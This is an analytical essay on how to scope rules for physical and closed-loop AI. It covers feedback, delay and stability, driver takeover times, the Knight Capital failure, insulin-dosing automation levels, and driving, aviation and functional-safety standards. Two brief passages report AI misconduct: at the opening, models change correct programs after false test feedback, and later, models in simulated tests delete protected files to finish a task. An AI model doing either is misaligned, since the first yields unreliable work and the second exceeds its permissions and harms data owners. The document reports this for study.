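These models are now old, but newer ones have the same problem. In *COBALT* (2026), more recent models received incorrect test results for programs they had written. They couldn't edit the tests, so the right response was to leave a correct program alone. Even the latest models often changed it anyway, and training on examples with faulty feedback only partly helped.

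None of these experiments involved a real audience or real files, so they can't show how much harm such loops cause in use. They do show a weakness in tests that examine one answer at a time. A tweet that looks acceptable in the first round is weak evidence of what the same model will write after several rounds of trying to please an audience.

### Loops that people partly fill

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) divides a control loop into sensing, decision-making and intervention, and argues that none of these has to come from a device. For example, a delivery company can intervene by promising its drivers a bonus for meeting a target. The loop can also be slow, as when managers collect data for years before making one decision.

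This division makes it easier to see what people contribute to the systems discussed so far.

| System | Sensing | Decision | Intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifting robot | Cameras and force sensors | Model | Motors |
| Dosing program wired to a pump | Patient monitor | Program | Pump |
| Dosing program that advises a nurse | Patient monitor | Program, then nurse | Nurse |
| Chatbot that explains how to lift | Nurse | Chatbot and nurse | Nurse |
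| Adaptive traffic signals | Road detectors | Software | Signals, then drivers |
| News recommender | Record of reading time | Model | Screen, then reader |

The loop stays closed when a nurse replaces the pump, provided the program still receives the monitor's readings of the drug's effect. Blood pressure responds to the dose the same way whoever delivers it. The nurse can refuse a bad dose, but how much protection that gives depends on the approval step, not on the feedback.

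The chatbot is a less stable case because the same software can be in an open or a closed loop, depending on how the nurse uses it. If the nurse asks one question and then lifts the patient, the loop is open because the chatbot receives no information about what happened. If the nurse stops halfway, types that the patient is slipping and asks what to do, the loop is closed.

This makes a scope clause hard to draft. If human actions can complete a loop, a rule for closed-loop AI covers almost any program that people consult more than once. If they can't, the rule may exclude the traffic signals, because drivers do the braking. The drafters could treat drivers as part of the environment that the signals control, but by the same reasoning a recommender's readers would be part of its environment.

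### Why the thermostat is a hard case

A thermostat measures a room's temperature and switches a heater on or off, and the heater changes what the thermostat measures next. This closes a physical loop with no person involved, but hardly anyone would want AI rules to cover it. *Physical AI* acknowledges that "the loop itself is not new", since conventional automation already uses feedback.

Similar devices are common in industry. Åström and Murray cite a 2002 survey of more than 11,000 controllers in refining, chemicals, and pulp and paper, which found that 97% of regulatory controllers used one standard method. That method bases its correction on the current error, the accumulated past error and the rate of change. A rule for every closed loop with a physical effect would mostly cover equipment like this, which engineers have long known how to test.

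Justifying rules specific to AI requires some further property. The ability to set goals is one candidate, but a rule limited to machines that choose their own goals would exclude most of the robots that worry regulators. Chin and colleagues observe that a person chooses the thermostat's target temperature, so the thermostat sets no goals of its own. The same is true of the robot that moves the patient to the wheelchair, because the nurse decides on the transfer and the robot only carries it out.

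The severity of possible harm doesn't separate the cases either. An incubator for premature babies could switch its heater on and off by the same simple rule as a thermostat, and a fault could kill a baby. The incubator needs strict regulation, but rules for medical equipment can provide that without mentioning AI.

*Physical AI* treats adaptation to unforeseen conditions as the difference, which comes closer but has no clear threshold. A more practical question is whether an inspector can work out from the design what the controller will do throughout its operating domain. An inspector can do this for a thermostat that switches on below 19°C and off above 21°C, and a technician could check the whole range in an afternoon. The lifting robot's response to a flinch comes from training data, and no list of tests covers every way a patient might move. A thermostat that learns when a family usually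 comes home would also be hard to predict, but it can only switch a heater, and a separate cutoff can keep the heater from getting dangerously hot. The case for AI-specific rules is therefore strongest where a learned decision could cause serious harm despite other safeguards.

That criterion doesn't depend on feedback, so it would cover an open-loop system in which a trained model sets a single drug dose and never receives another measurement from the patient. It would also cover a model that only chooses targets for ordinary controllers. Åström and Murray describe advanced control systems in which a higher layer sends target values to simple controllers connected to the sensors and actuators. If a learned model in the higher layer chose a dangerous pressure, the controller below would hold that pressure accurately, and an inspector who examined only the lower loop would find nothing wrong.

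Feedback matters more for deciding how to test a system. Two robots may each make the right movement 99% of the time, but one corrects a slipping grip while the other continues the lift, so their errors lead to very different injuries. Evaluators need to run closed-loop systems for many steps in surroundings that react to them, and repeat the tests when retraining changes the model. The same applies to a news recommender, so a rule could require closed-loop testing for both robots and recommenders, and reserve force limits and emergency stops for robots.

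## Real-time constraints and effects that cannot be undone

Feedback helps a machine only if the correction arrives in time. If a lifting robot detects that a patient is slipping but tightens its hold two seconds later, the patient falls even though the robot made the right decision. Two common reasons for treating physical AI separately from other software are that it faces deadlines like this and that physical harm is often permanent. Both reasons are sound, but they also apply to some programs that have no body.

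### Soft, firm and hard deadlines

The computer scientist Hermann Kopetz, in *Real-Time Systems*, defined a real-time computer system as one whose correctness depends on when it produces its results as well as on what the results are. Engineers classify its deadlines by what happens when the system misses them. Schirmeier (2026), in *Real-Time Scheduling*, a university lecture, gives the three usual classes:

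- After a soft deadline, the result is still useful. A nurse who waits ten extra seconds for the chatbot's advice on placing a sling can still use it.
- After a firm deadline, the result is worthless. A program that bids in an online auction gains nothing from a bid that arrives after the close.
- Missing a hard deadline may be catastrophic. The lifting robot's reaction to a slip has a hard deadline.

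A single hard deadline makes the whole system a hard real-time system. The lifting robot is one even if its spoken greeting can wait.

*Introduction to Real-Time Systems* (Puschner, 2024) stresses that the environment sets a real-time system's deadline, and lists the belief that "real-time" means "fast" among the common misconceptions. A greenhouse heater may have several minutes to respond, while a motor controller has a few thousandths of a second. Both need a predictable worst-case response time. A model that usually answers in 0.05 seconds but occasionally takes two seconds is unfit to catch a falling patient, even though its average response time is excellent.

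Designers of hard real-time systems therefore have to show by analysis that the system meets its deadlines, even under the heaviest load and the faults they have specified. Testing alone is weaker evidence. Puschner gives the example of a pipe bursting in a nuclear reactor, which can set off many alarms at once. The computer then has the most work when a late answer would matter most, and ordinary load tests may never create that situation.

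Edward Lee's *Cyber Physical Systems* (2008) argued that standard computing tools are badly suited to this work because they leave out timing. A program written in C can run exactly as written and still miss a deadline, because C has no way to specify how long a step may take. Timing depends on the processor and whatever else is running. Lee reported that makers of fly-by-wire aircraft buy a 50-year supply of microprocessors all at once, because a different chip could change the timing and force them to certify the software again. Even fixing a bug can be risky, because the fix could also change the timing.

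Lee's point about conventional software also applies to learned models. If a manufacturer replaces a robot's model with a larger one, the robot may make better decisions but make them later. Tests that score only the decisions would show an improvement, even if the robot had become more dangerous.

### How delay makes a loop unstable

The robot that follows a line down a hospital corridor shows what lateness does to a feedback loop. In the earlier calculation, it steered back by a share K of its error as soon as it measured the error. Now suppose that each correction uses a measurement from d seconds ago, and leave out the worn wheel so that delay is the only problem:

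x(k+1) = x(k) − K·x(k−d)

The robot starts 10 cm left of the line and has been there long enough that all its stored measurements are 10. With K = 0.8, the results depend on the delay as follows.

| Delay | Stable if K is between 0 and | Error in cm when K = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 10, 2, 0.4, 0.08 |
| 1 second | 1 | 10, 2, −6, −7.6, −2.8, 3.3, 5.5, 2.9, −1.5 |
| 2 seconds | 0.618 | 10, 2, −6, −14, −15.6, −10.8, 0.4, 12.9, 21.5 |

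With a two-second delay, the robot first steers 8 cm to the right, which leaves it 2 cm from the line. It should now almost stop steering, but its next two corrections still use old measurements of 10 cm. It moves another 8 cm each time and ends up 14 cm past the line. When it steers back, it overshoots again for the same reason, and each swing is wider than the one before. With a one-second delay the robot also overshoots, but the swings shrink.

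The general rule is that the loop is stable only if

0 < K < 2cos(dπ/(2d+1))

Matsunaga (1999), in *The asymptotic stability of xₙ₊₁ − xₙ + Axₙ₋ₖ = 0*, credits this result to earlier work by Levin and May and by Kuruklis. To derive it, suppose the error is multiplied by the same number λ every second. Substituting this into the equation gives λ^(d+1) − λ^d + K = 0. The error dies away if every solution λ, including the complex ones, has a size below 1. As K rises, the first solutions reach size 1 at the limit in the formula. At that limit, the error oscillates forever without growing or shrinking, and with a two-second delay each full oscillation takes ten seconds.

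A designer can make the delayed robot stable by having it steer more gently, but a steady push will then move it farther from the line. With K = 0.3, the robot stays stable with a two-second delay. If the worn wheel pushes it 1 cm to the left every second, it settles 1/K, or about 3.3 cm, from the line, compared with 1.25 cm for a robot that can safely use K = 0.8. With a ten-second delay, K has to stay below 0.15, so the robot would settle at least 6.7 cm from the line.

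This is a problem for robots that rely on large models, which may run on distant computers. Ando's *A Roadmap for Physical AI Foundation Models in Robotics* proposes dividing the work by how long it can wait. Remote data centers would do the planning that can take seconds or days, and on-site computers would handle decisions that take between milliseconds and seconds. The robot itself would control its motors, avoid collisions and keep the final authority to stop. It would also treat the large model's output as a proposal that expires, for example after 500 milliseconds, so that it never acts on stale output. The scheme is a design without test results, but its expiry rule would have kept the corridor robot from steering by a two-second-old measurement.

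### How long a person needs to step in

A human supervisor is part of the loop too, and a slow one. Supervision can prevent harm only if

time to notice + time to decide + time to act < time to harm

A car is driving itself at 30 meters per second (108 km/h) when its software reaches a situation it can't handle and asks the driver to take over. If an obstacle is 100 meters ahead, the car will reach it in 3.3 seconds at that speed.

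*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviewed 100 articles on handovers of vehicle control. It measured takeover time from the request to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. In one collection of 520 cases, study averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds. Another 1,143 cases, from four vehicle manufacturers, had a mean of 1.14 seconds.

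At 30 meters per second, a driver who takes 2.72 seconds to react travels 82 meters before touching the brake. Stopping takes about another 64 meters on a dry road, assuming hard braking at 7 meters per second squared, so the car hits the obstacle at about 25 meters per second. The driver who reacts in 1.14 seconds stops with less than 2 meters to spare. "Time to act" therefore has to include the machine's response time, which for a heavy vehicle can be longer than the driver's reaction time.

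Average takeover times are also a poor basis for design. Liang and colleagues found that takeover times are usually skewed, with a minority of drivers needing far longer than the mean. They recommend that a car predict how long its driver will need and add a buffer. In the studies that allowed the calculation, the suggested buffer averaged 6 seconds, on top of a mean takeover time of 2.65 seconds. Researchers have often used a total of 7 seconds, or 210 meters at this speed, but they disagree about whether that is enough. Suggested totals range from 5 to 15 seconds, or 150 to 450 meters. Giving every driver the longest warning doesn't solve the problem, because drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm.

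All these figures assume that the car asks for help. For *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* (2025), Li, Zhou and colleagues used a test track to recreate the conditions of two 2022 crashes. The cars in those crashes were steering and controlling their own speed under a driver's supervision, and neither gave any warning before the collision. The two cars on the track never issued a takeover request either, although they sometimes gave warnings. Counting a warning as a request, the researchers concluded that drivers need at least 4.12 seconds to take over speed control and 1.87 seconds to take over steering. They tested only two drivers, both young, experienced and briefed in advance, so ordinary drivers may well need longer. When a car gives no signal at all, the driver first has to notice that something is wrong, which can take any amount of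 time.

Real-time constraints rule out some kinds of supervision. A robot's controller adjusts its motors many times a second, so nobody can approve each adjustment. A nurse can choose the robot's task and press the stop button, but automatic limits have to cover anything that happens too fast for a nurse to stop. Real-time constraints also apply to urgent medical advice, because a nurse may have no time to check it.

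### When there is no reset

Speed matters more because people cannot always repair the damage afterward. *Physical AI* points out that a simulated robot can restart from a saved state, while the physical world generally has no exact, easy reset. A spilled chemical or a contaminated sample may be very hard or impossible to put right. When planning an action, a robot therefore has to account for whether it could recover from the resulting state, as well as how likely the action is to succeed. A robot reaching past a full beaker might sensibly take a slower route even if the direct one almost always works.

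Irreversibility is a matter of degree. A dented wall needs filler and paint, a broken wrist takes weeks to heal and may never recover fully, and death is permanent. Whether an effect can be undone is also a separate question from how fast it happens. A badly set irrigation controller could kill an orchard over a summer, even though someone would have plenty of time to notice. A sorting robot can put a parcel in the wrong bin faster than anyone could stop it, but a worker can move the parcel back.

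Both properties matter to the oversight condition, because the relevant time is how long people have before the harm becomes permanent or very costly to repair. A robot can shelve a vial in the wrong place in a second, but the hospital can still catch the error at any point before someone uses the vial. The nurse has no such interval if the lifting robot drops a patient, because the patient is hurt on landing.

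### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Automated trading systems have no motors, but their mistakes can be fast and permanent. Knight Capital was a US brokerage that accounted for roughly a tenth of trading in listed US shares. On August 1, 2012, a software fault cost it more than $460 million. The program followed fixed rules and used no learned model.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) investigated and published its findings in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled without admitting or denying them. Knight used a program called a router to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. In late July, a technician installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth, which still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new orders carried a marker that happened to switch on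 this old function. The function had once counted the shares it traded and stopped when an order was complete, but Knight had moved the counter elsewhere in 2005 without retesting the old code. The eighth server therefore kept sending orders indefinitely.

Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but the router never received that information, so the control loop was open.

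The router turned 212 small customer orders into 4 million trades in 45 minutes, or nearly 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and owed about $3.15 billion of other shares that it had sold without owning. It eventually lost roughly $10 million for each minute of the malfunction. The trading also affected other investors, since prices moved by more than 10% in 37 stocks in which Knight made over half the trades.

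Knight's staff could not have approved 1,500 trades a second, but 45 minutes was long enough to switch off the program. Senior staff saw the unwanted positions growing when the market opened, but their monitoring tool didn't display the limits for each account, sent no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. Much of the delay came from deciding what to do. Knight had no procedure that told its technicians when to disconnect a faulty system, so they tried to repair it while it was still trading. In one attempt they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated the old function on those servers too. Staff could have noticed the fault earlier, because the system sent them 97 emails about an error before the market opened, but Knight had not designed those messages as alerts and nobody acted on them.

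US regulators had already adopted a rule in 2010 to prevent this kind of failure. Rule 15c3-5 requires brokers with market access to have controls reasonably designed to block orders before they reach the market if they would exceed preset credit or capital limits, fall outside set ranges for price or size, or appear to be duplicates. Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but the limit wasn't connected to anything that could stop the router. Knight agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule.

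The SEC did not list a kill switch among the rule's requirements, although it faulted Knight for lacking clear guidance on when to disconnect. In the EU, Delegated Regulation 2017/589 explicitly requires investment firms that trade by algorithm to have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders. It also requires pre-trade limits on the price, value and volume of orders and on the number of messages a firm sends. These limits are especially important because a kill function can't reverse a completed trade. Exchanges cancel some obviously mistaken trades, but the rest generally stand.

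These controls have close equivalents in robotics. A capital limit caps the damage a faulty router can do, much as a force limit does for a faulty robot arm, and a kill function is an emergency stop for orders. Financial regulators adopted both controls without needing to decide whether a trading program is embodied.

### Software agents that delete and disclose

Software agents, which are models that use tools such as email and file systems to carry out tasks, raise the same objection to a body criterion. An agent told to free up space on a hospital server could delete years of patient records in seconds. In simulated tests, language models have already tried similar things, such as deleting protected files to finish a task. If the case for special rules rests on fast and permanent harm, it seems to cover the hospital agent as well as the lifting robot.

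A defender of the body criterion could answer that deleted data, unlike a broken hip, can be restored from a cheap, exact copy. This difference is real, and it explains why many software errors that look alarming end with a technician restoring yesterday's backup. But that works only if someone made the copy, the agent had no permission to delete it, and nothing important has happened since. Even a perfect backup can't reverse the disclosure once an agent has emailed patient records to a stranger, or help a patient who received the wrong drug while an allergy record was missing.

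So the objection succeeds. Speed and irreversibility can each occur with or without a body, in any combination.

| Speed and permanence | With a body | Without a body |
|---|---|---|
| Fast, hard to undo | Car hits a pedestrian | Router executes millions of trades |
| Fast, easy to undo | Robot drops a parcel in the wrong bin | Filter sends a wanted email to the spam folder |
| Slow, hard to undo | Irrigation controller kills an orchard | Archive program gradually erases the only copies of old records |
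| Slow, easy to undo | Thermostat overheats an empty room | Scheduling program proposes a bad roster for next month |

A body is still useful evidence, because machines that move near people often have hard deadlines and their effects can rarely be undone. An inspector who knows only that a system has motors therefore has good reason to look closely. But a rule based on having a body instead of these properties would miss the trading router and the file-deleting agent, and would impose emergency procedures on some slow, harmless machines.

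Whether a system has a body matters more for the choice of remedy. Software designers can often delay harm long enough to give a person a realistic chance to step in, for example by keeping deleted files for 30 days or holding a large payment for an hour. The designers of the lifting robot can make it move more slowly, but they can't delay the impact by an hour after a slip.

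## The steps between giving advice and acting

Advice and action are the ends of a scale, and a system's place on it largely determines who can catch its mistakes. A program that handles large payments, for example, could only recommend them and leave a person to make them. It could also prepare each payment and wait for a person's approval, or hold each one for an hour before sending it so that someone has time to cancel.

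Insulin dosing is a good example because devices exist at every step. People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, so they inject it several times a day or wear a pump. Too much insulin can cause unconsciousness or death within hours.

### Four functions that a machine can take over

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divided the work that people and machines share into four functions. For insulin, they look like this:

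- Acquiring information: a sensor under the skin measures glucose.
- Analyzing information: software works out that glucose is rising and estimates where it will be in half an hour.
- Selecting a decision: the user or the software chooses a dose.
- Carrying out the action: the insulin enters the body.

Designers can automate each function to a different degree. A glucose sensor fully automates the measuring, even if the user works out every dose on paper and injects it by hand. Calling a device "automated" is therefore vague unless the speaker specifies which function they mean.

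The degree of automation matters too. An older ten-level scale by Sheridan and Verplank, on which the 2000 model built, runs from a computer that offers no help to one that acts without human involvement. At one middle level, the computer acts only if a person approves, while at the next it acts unless a person vetoes the action within a set time. If an insulin user falls asleep, a pump that needs approval delivers nothing, but a pump that allows a veto delivers the dose. Either design could satisfy a rule that only requires "human oversight".

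Parasuraman and colleagues also stressed that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. An earlier experiment, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, found one such change. Thirty people worked on a simulated control task while the experimenters varied how people and the computer divided the work of monitoring the displays, generating options, choosing among them and carrying out the choice. While the automation worked, people benefited most when the computer carried out the choice. When it failed, people who had not been carrying out the actions themselves recovered less well. One small simulation is limited evidence, but the result suggests that automating the last function makes it harder for people to recover when the automation fails.

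### One wrong reading, four insulin devices

Ragusa, Guiducci and Cavallo (2027), in *From AI-Enabled Remote Patient Monitoring Toward Agentic Robotics*, graded care systems by decision–action coupling, meaning how directly a system's decision leads to an action. Their scale has four levels:

- A0: the system senses, predicts or passes on data, without supporting a decision.
- A1: the system analyzes, alerts or recommends, and people keep the authority to act.
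- A2: the system proposes, prepares or triggers an action that needs a person's authorization or supervision.
- A3: the system acts without immediate confirmation, within set rules.

Suppose a user's glucose is 120 milligrams per deciliter, which is exactly their target, but a faulty sensor reads 240. One unit of insulin lowers this user's glucose by about 30. A common formula for the correcting dose is

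dose = (reading − target) / (fall per unit) − insulin still active

If no earlier insulin is still active, the formula gives (240 − 120)/30, or 4 units. The correct dose is zero, because the user's glucose is actually 120. In theory, 4 units would lower it to zero, and confusion can set in at around 50.

With a glucose display (A0), the user sees 240 and does everything else. If they remember that they haven't eaten since breakfast, or find the jump implausible, they may check the reading with a fingertip blood test. They can do this when they read the number, work out the dose or prepare the injection. They can also make mistakes of their own, such as miscalculating the dose or forgetting the insulin they took an hour ago.

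A dose calculator (A1) prevents those slips. But it displays only the dose, such as "4 units", and a user who no longer does the sum has less reason to think about the reading used to calculate it. The user still has to dial and inject the dose, which leaves time to reconsider, although people often follow automated advice that they should question.

A pump that waits for confirmation (A2) has the 4 units ready and delivers them when the user presses a button. The user's check may last two seconds. Doing nothing is still safe, because no insulin flows until the button is pressed. The pump may also have a maximum dose, but 4 units is an ordinary amount and would probably be under it.

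With an automatic pump (A3), nobody reviews the dose, so the protection has to be in place beforehand, such as a cap on insulin per hour or a check that rejects readings that change faster than glucose can. In practice, the last person who could have prevented the overdose is an engineer who chose those limits, perhaps years earlier. Feedback doesn't correct this error either, because a sensor stuck at 240 shows 240 whatever the insulin does. The formula subtracts active insulin, so the pump won't add another 4 units every few minutes, but it will top up the dose as the first insulin wears off.

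| Device | Level | What the user still does | What can stop the wrong dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose display | A0 | Interprets the reading, chooses the dose, injects | The user, at any of these points |
| Dose calculator | A1 | Judges the suggested dose, injects | The user, if they question the number |
| Pump that waits for confirmation | A2 | Presses a button | The user, briefly, and any automatic limits |
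| Automatic pump | A3 | Enters settings, responds to alarms | Automatic limits and checks |

Each step up the scale therefore moves the job of catching errors from the user, who knows what they ate and how they feel, toward the manufacturer, whose software lacks that information but runs continuously. This can be safer for the user. If glucose falls at three in the morning, an automatic pump can cut the insulin, while a pump that waits for confirmation can only sound an alarm, which may not wake anyone. Moving the automatic pump down to A2 to make it safer might put some users in more danger.

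The steps also affect what investigators can learn after an accident. *Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the action a model recommends may differ from the one people approve, the one the system commands and the one that happens. A calculator might recommend 4 units, the user might approve 3, and a kinked tube might let through only 1. Anyone who sees only the recommendation and the user's later glucose could blame the wrong step. A useful log would record each of these amounts separately, including the user's choice if the device gives them one.

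Safety engineers have long given weight to the person who acts on a system's output. In functional safety, a safety integrity level is a grade for how dependable a safety function must be. *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) argues that an AI system may need such a level, like any other control system, depending on the consequences of failure. Assistance systems, however, would normally need none "if a human can always override the system". An override button alone meets that condition only formally. In the insulin example, the user of the calculator can always refuse the dose, but to catch a wrong one, the user has to be alert, suspect the number and have some other way of measuring glucose.

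### How closely care systems connect decisions to actions

Ragusa and colleagues applied their scale to published research on remote patient monitoring and assisted living. They searched three databases for peer-reviewed papers in English from 2018 to April 2026 and found 448 after removing duplicates. Two reviewers screened these independently and agreed closely on which to include. The final set had 113 papers, of which 93 described a specific system and 20 gave background.

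| Level | Robots and other embodied systems | Other systems | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| A0 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| A1 | 6 | 61 | 67 |
| A2 | 6 | 8 | 14 |
| A3 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Total | 16 | 77 | 93 |

Most of the systems (72.0%) only advise, which places them at A1, while 23.7% are at A2 or A3. The share at A2 or A3 has not risen steadily. It was 25.9% in 2018–2020, 13.6% in 2021–2023 and 27.3% after that. In 2021–2023, machine-learning prediction became more common while the share of systems with authority to act fell, so better predictions mostly went to a dashboard for someone to read. A system with simple fixed rules can be at A3 if its designers connected it to a device. A model's sophistication is therefore a poor guide to where its output goes, and a scope clause based on sophistication would miss the difference between advising and acting.

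Nine of the 16 embodied systems were at the upper levels, A2 or A3, compared with 13 of the 77 others. Ragusa and colleagues compared the two groups with Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples. The odds were 9 to 7 for the embodied systems and 13 to 64 for the rest, an odds ratio of 6.33. If embodiment and coupling were unrelated, a difference at least this large would appear in about two of every thousand samples (p = 0.002).

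The association is probably real within this set of papers, but its size is uncertain. A standard approximation from the same counts gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2 to 20. The review included robots only if they were part of a larger monitoring or care system, and its search excluded surgical robots, so the figures don't describe medical robots in general. Ragusa and colleagues caution that a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for high coupling.

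Of the 22 systems at A2 or A3, 13 had no robot body, so a rule limited to robots would miss most of the systems that prepare or carry out actions. It would also cover seven robots that only monitored or advised. A system without a robot body may still have actuators. For example, DOMUS, an A3 system that the review counts as not embodied, controls devices in the home.

The review's other main result is that few of the systems had reached sustained use outside the laboratory. It found 52 prototypes or laboratory tests, 30 pilots or other trials with real users, and four systems in sustained use. All four were at A1. One monitors the symptoms of cancer patients at 33 centers in France and Belgium, and the others follow people with heart failure, lung transplant recipients at home, and residents of assisted-living communities. Seven systems at A2 or A3 had reached real users. Only two of them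 were at A3, and neither of those two had a robot.

Ragusa and colleagues suggest, plausibly, that advisory systems reach routine use more easily because a person still makes the final decision. Four systems are too few to test this, and they do not claim to show cause and effect. The review found no A3 systems in routine use, but there are some elsewhere in medicine. In 2016, the US Food and Drug Administration approved the first pump that automatically raises and lowers background insulin. Many people with diabetes now rely on such pumps every day, though most still have to enter their meals. An acting system can evidently reach routine use when its task is narrow and the dose is firmly limited.

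The reviewers also recorded whether each paper described any governance, such as human oversight, a way to override the system or a log of its actions. For 20 of the 67 systems at A1, they found none or too little information to tell. The same was true of one of the 14 systems at A2 and two of the eight at A3. Some of these systems may have had safeguards that the papers didn't describe, perhaps because their authors thought a dashboard needed no explanation. If so, they were relying on clinicians to catch errors without explaining how clinicians would do it.

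### Where standards draw the line

Standards for cars, aircraft and industrial safety classify systems by how much they act, but each standard measures something different, so the same device can be at the top of one scale and the bottom of another.

SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), usually known as J3016, defines six levels. At Level 0, a person does all the driving. At Levels 1 and 2, the car steers, controls its speed or both, while the person supervises. From Level 3 up, the automated system does the driving. At Level 3, it drives only under certain conditions and a person must be ready to take over. At Level 5, it can drive everywhere a human driver could.

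Automatic emergency braking doesn't raise a car's level of driving automation. J3016 excludes it, along with electronic stability control and some lane-keeping aids, because these systems act briefly instead of driving for a sustained period. SAE Update's *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2022) lists emergency braking as a Level 0 feature, under "warnings and momentary assistance". But emergency braking would be at A3 on the scale that Ragusa and colleagues use for care systems, because it acts without anyone's confirmation.

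SAE's choice makes sense for settling who is driving. A car that automatically brakes for one second still has a human driver. J3016 treats even a person who stops watching the road while using adaptive cruise control as the driver, because the system's design determines the role, regardless of how well the person performs it. But the levels are a poor guide to physical danger. A car that brakes hard for an obstacle that isn't there can cause a crash within that second, and a rule limited to Level 3 and above would not cover it.

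European aviation uses a scale closer to the insulin example. EASA (2026), the EU's aviation safety agency, described four levels in a paper for a September conference of aviation authorities:

- Level 0: AI gathers and analyzes information without dealing directly with a user and without a link to decision-making.
- Level 1: AI helps people acquire information, analyze it or make decisions.
- Level 2: AI decides or acts automatically under human oversight.
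- Level 3: AI operates with limited or no human intervention in real time.

By analogy, Level 1 would include both the glucose display and the dose calculator, since both help a user who still makes the decision. The main distinction is between helping someone decide and deciding automatically, whether or not the machine has moving parts. Software that automatically reassigns aircraft to routes could be at Level 2 even if it doesn't operate the aircraft's control surfaces.

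Even a system at a low level can need scrutiny. EASA proposes that AI tools used by aviation organizations may need no formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies their output. If people rely on unverified output for a safety-related task, the tool should need qualification in proportion to the risk. This is a better test than whether a person is present, and EASA warns that having a human "in the loop" is not enough by itself. Under this test, the dose calculator would need qualification unless users checked its doses independently, which would defeat the purpose of using it.

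Much of the aviation scheme still consists of guidance or proposals. EASA published proposed specifications on trustworthy AI in November 2025. A draft of its latest concept paper, which extends the guidance to Level 3, was open for comment until August 12, 2026.

*Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) adapts J3016's levels to organizations' information systems, which have no physical machinery. At its Level 2, software recommends actions from a fixed list and a person decides whether to carry them out. At Level 3, the software carries out actions of low or moderate importance by itself, and at Level 4 it also carries out important ones, within a limited domain. Where a car would fall back to a safe stop, the model has the system return to an earlier stable state. This is possible for a database with good backups, but not for an insulin pump that has already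 delivered a dose.

### Usage levels in functional safety

Industrial safety engineers draw the line in yet another place. Their main guidance on AI is ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from the two international standards bodies, which the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) reproduces without changes. It classifies AI by its relation to a safety function, such as the interlock on an elevator door. Its labels unfortunately resemble those of Ragusa and colleagues, but they mean something else:

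- Usage level A1: AI is part of a safety-related system and can make that system's decisions automatically.
- Usage level A2: AI is part of such a system but can't make its decisions, for instance because it only diagnoses faults.
- Usage levels B1 and B2: developers use AI only while building the system. The two levels differ in whether the function they build can make automated decisions.
- Usage level C: AI is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly.
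- Usage level D: AI is outside the safety function and well enough separated from it to have no effect on it.

An automatic insulin pump might have a learned dosing model and a simple, separate circuit that caps the insulin per hour. Medical devices have their own standards, but the pump shows how the classification works. The cap is the safety function. The dosing model is outside it, so the model's usage level is probably C, even though its decision–action coupling is the highest on the scale. If the model also decided when to shut off insulin to prevent dangerously low glucose, that part would be a safety function at usage level A1.

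Functional safety engineers reduce risk first by designing out the danger, then by adding guards and protective devices, and finally by giving users information. TR 5469 deals with the protective devices and offers no methods for AI in the other two steps, so it does not cover AI-written instructions for using a machine. It does cover some AI that informs people in control rooms, such as a simulator that shows a supervisor the likely results of a decision. Such AI would be at usage level C or D.

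TR 5469 also cautions that a human supervisor may not reduce risk enough and can add to it. In its example, an automated car is driving slowly because of black ice. The driver hasn't noticed the ice, doesn't understand why the car is going so slowly, and takes over.

ISO/IEC TS 22440, a successor to TR 5469 that will set requirements, is still in preparation. Comments on the draft of its third part, which gives examples, closed on April 11, 2026, and DIN, the German standards body, lists the first part as a project. The first part covers nearly the same uses of AI as TR 5469: inside a safety function, in equipment that a conventional safety function protects, and as a tool for developing safety functions. Advice to users therefore seems likely to stay outside the scope.

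A recent design shows how hard it can be to place an advisory system on this scale. Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2026), in *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces*, built a warning system for ships taking on compressed hydrogen. If hydrogen leaks, one set of learned models estimates the leak rate, and another model forecasts where the gas will spread and estimates how uncertain that forecast is. Operators in a control room decide what to do. A separate, conventional shutdown system closes the valves if the gas reaches the concentration at which it can burn, regardless of the forecast. Flehmig and colleagues tested the models on data from a rectangular channel, not on a ship.

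They put the AI at usage level D because the shutdown works independently of it. The shutdown's wiring is separate, but the forecasts are meant to let operators act early enough to make a shutdown unnecessary. TR 5469's example of level C is AI that changes how often a safety system has to act. A good forecast would make shutdowns less frequent, and a falsely reassuring one could make them more frequent, so level C seems the better fit even though the AI operates no valve.

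At level D, engineers can use existing risk-reduction methods with any kind of AI, and the model may keep learning while in use. At level C, all learning has to happen before deployment, and many learned models need additional evidence. For the least understood kinds of AI, TR 5469 identifies no adequate methods at level C. Developers therefore have good reason to prefer D, so an inspector has to check how operators will use the forecast as well as how the system is wired.

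## When people follow advice as if it were a command

The main objection to exempting advisory systems, which recommend decisions to people, is that people who reliably follow the advice serve as the system's actuator. A nurse who gives every dose a program recommends affects the patient in the same way as a pump wired to that program.

If a program gives wrong advice in a fraction e of cases, and people follow it in a fraction f of those, then wrong advice leads to a wrong action in a fraction e × f of all cases. When the program is wired directly to a pump with no other safeguards, the pump carries out every wrong output, so f is 1.

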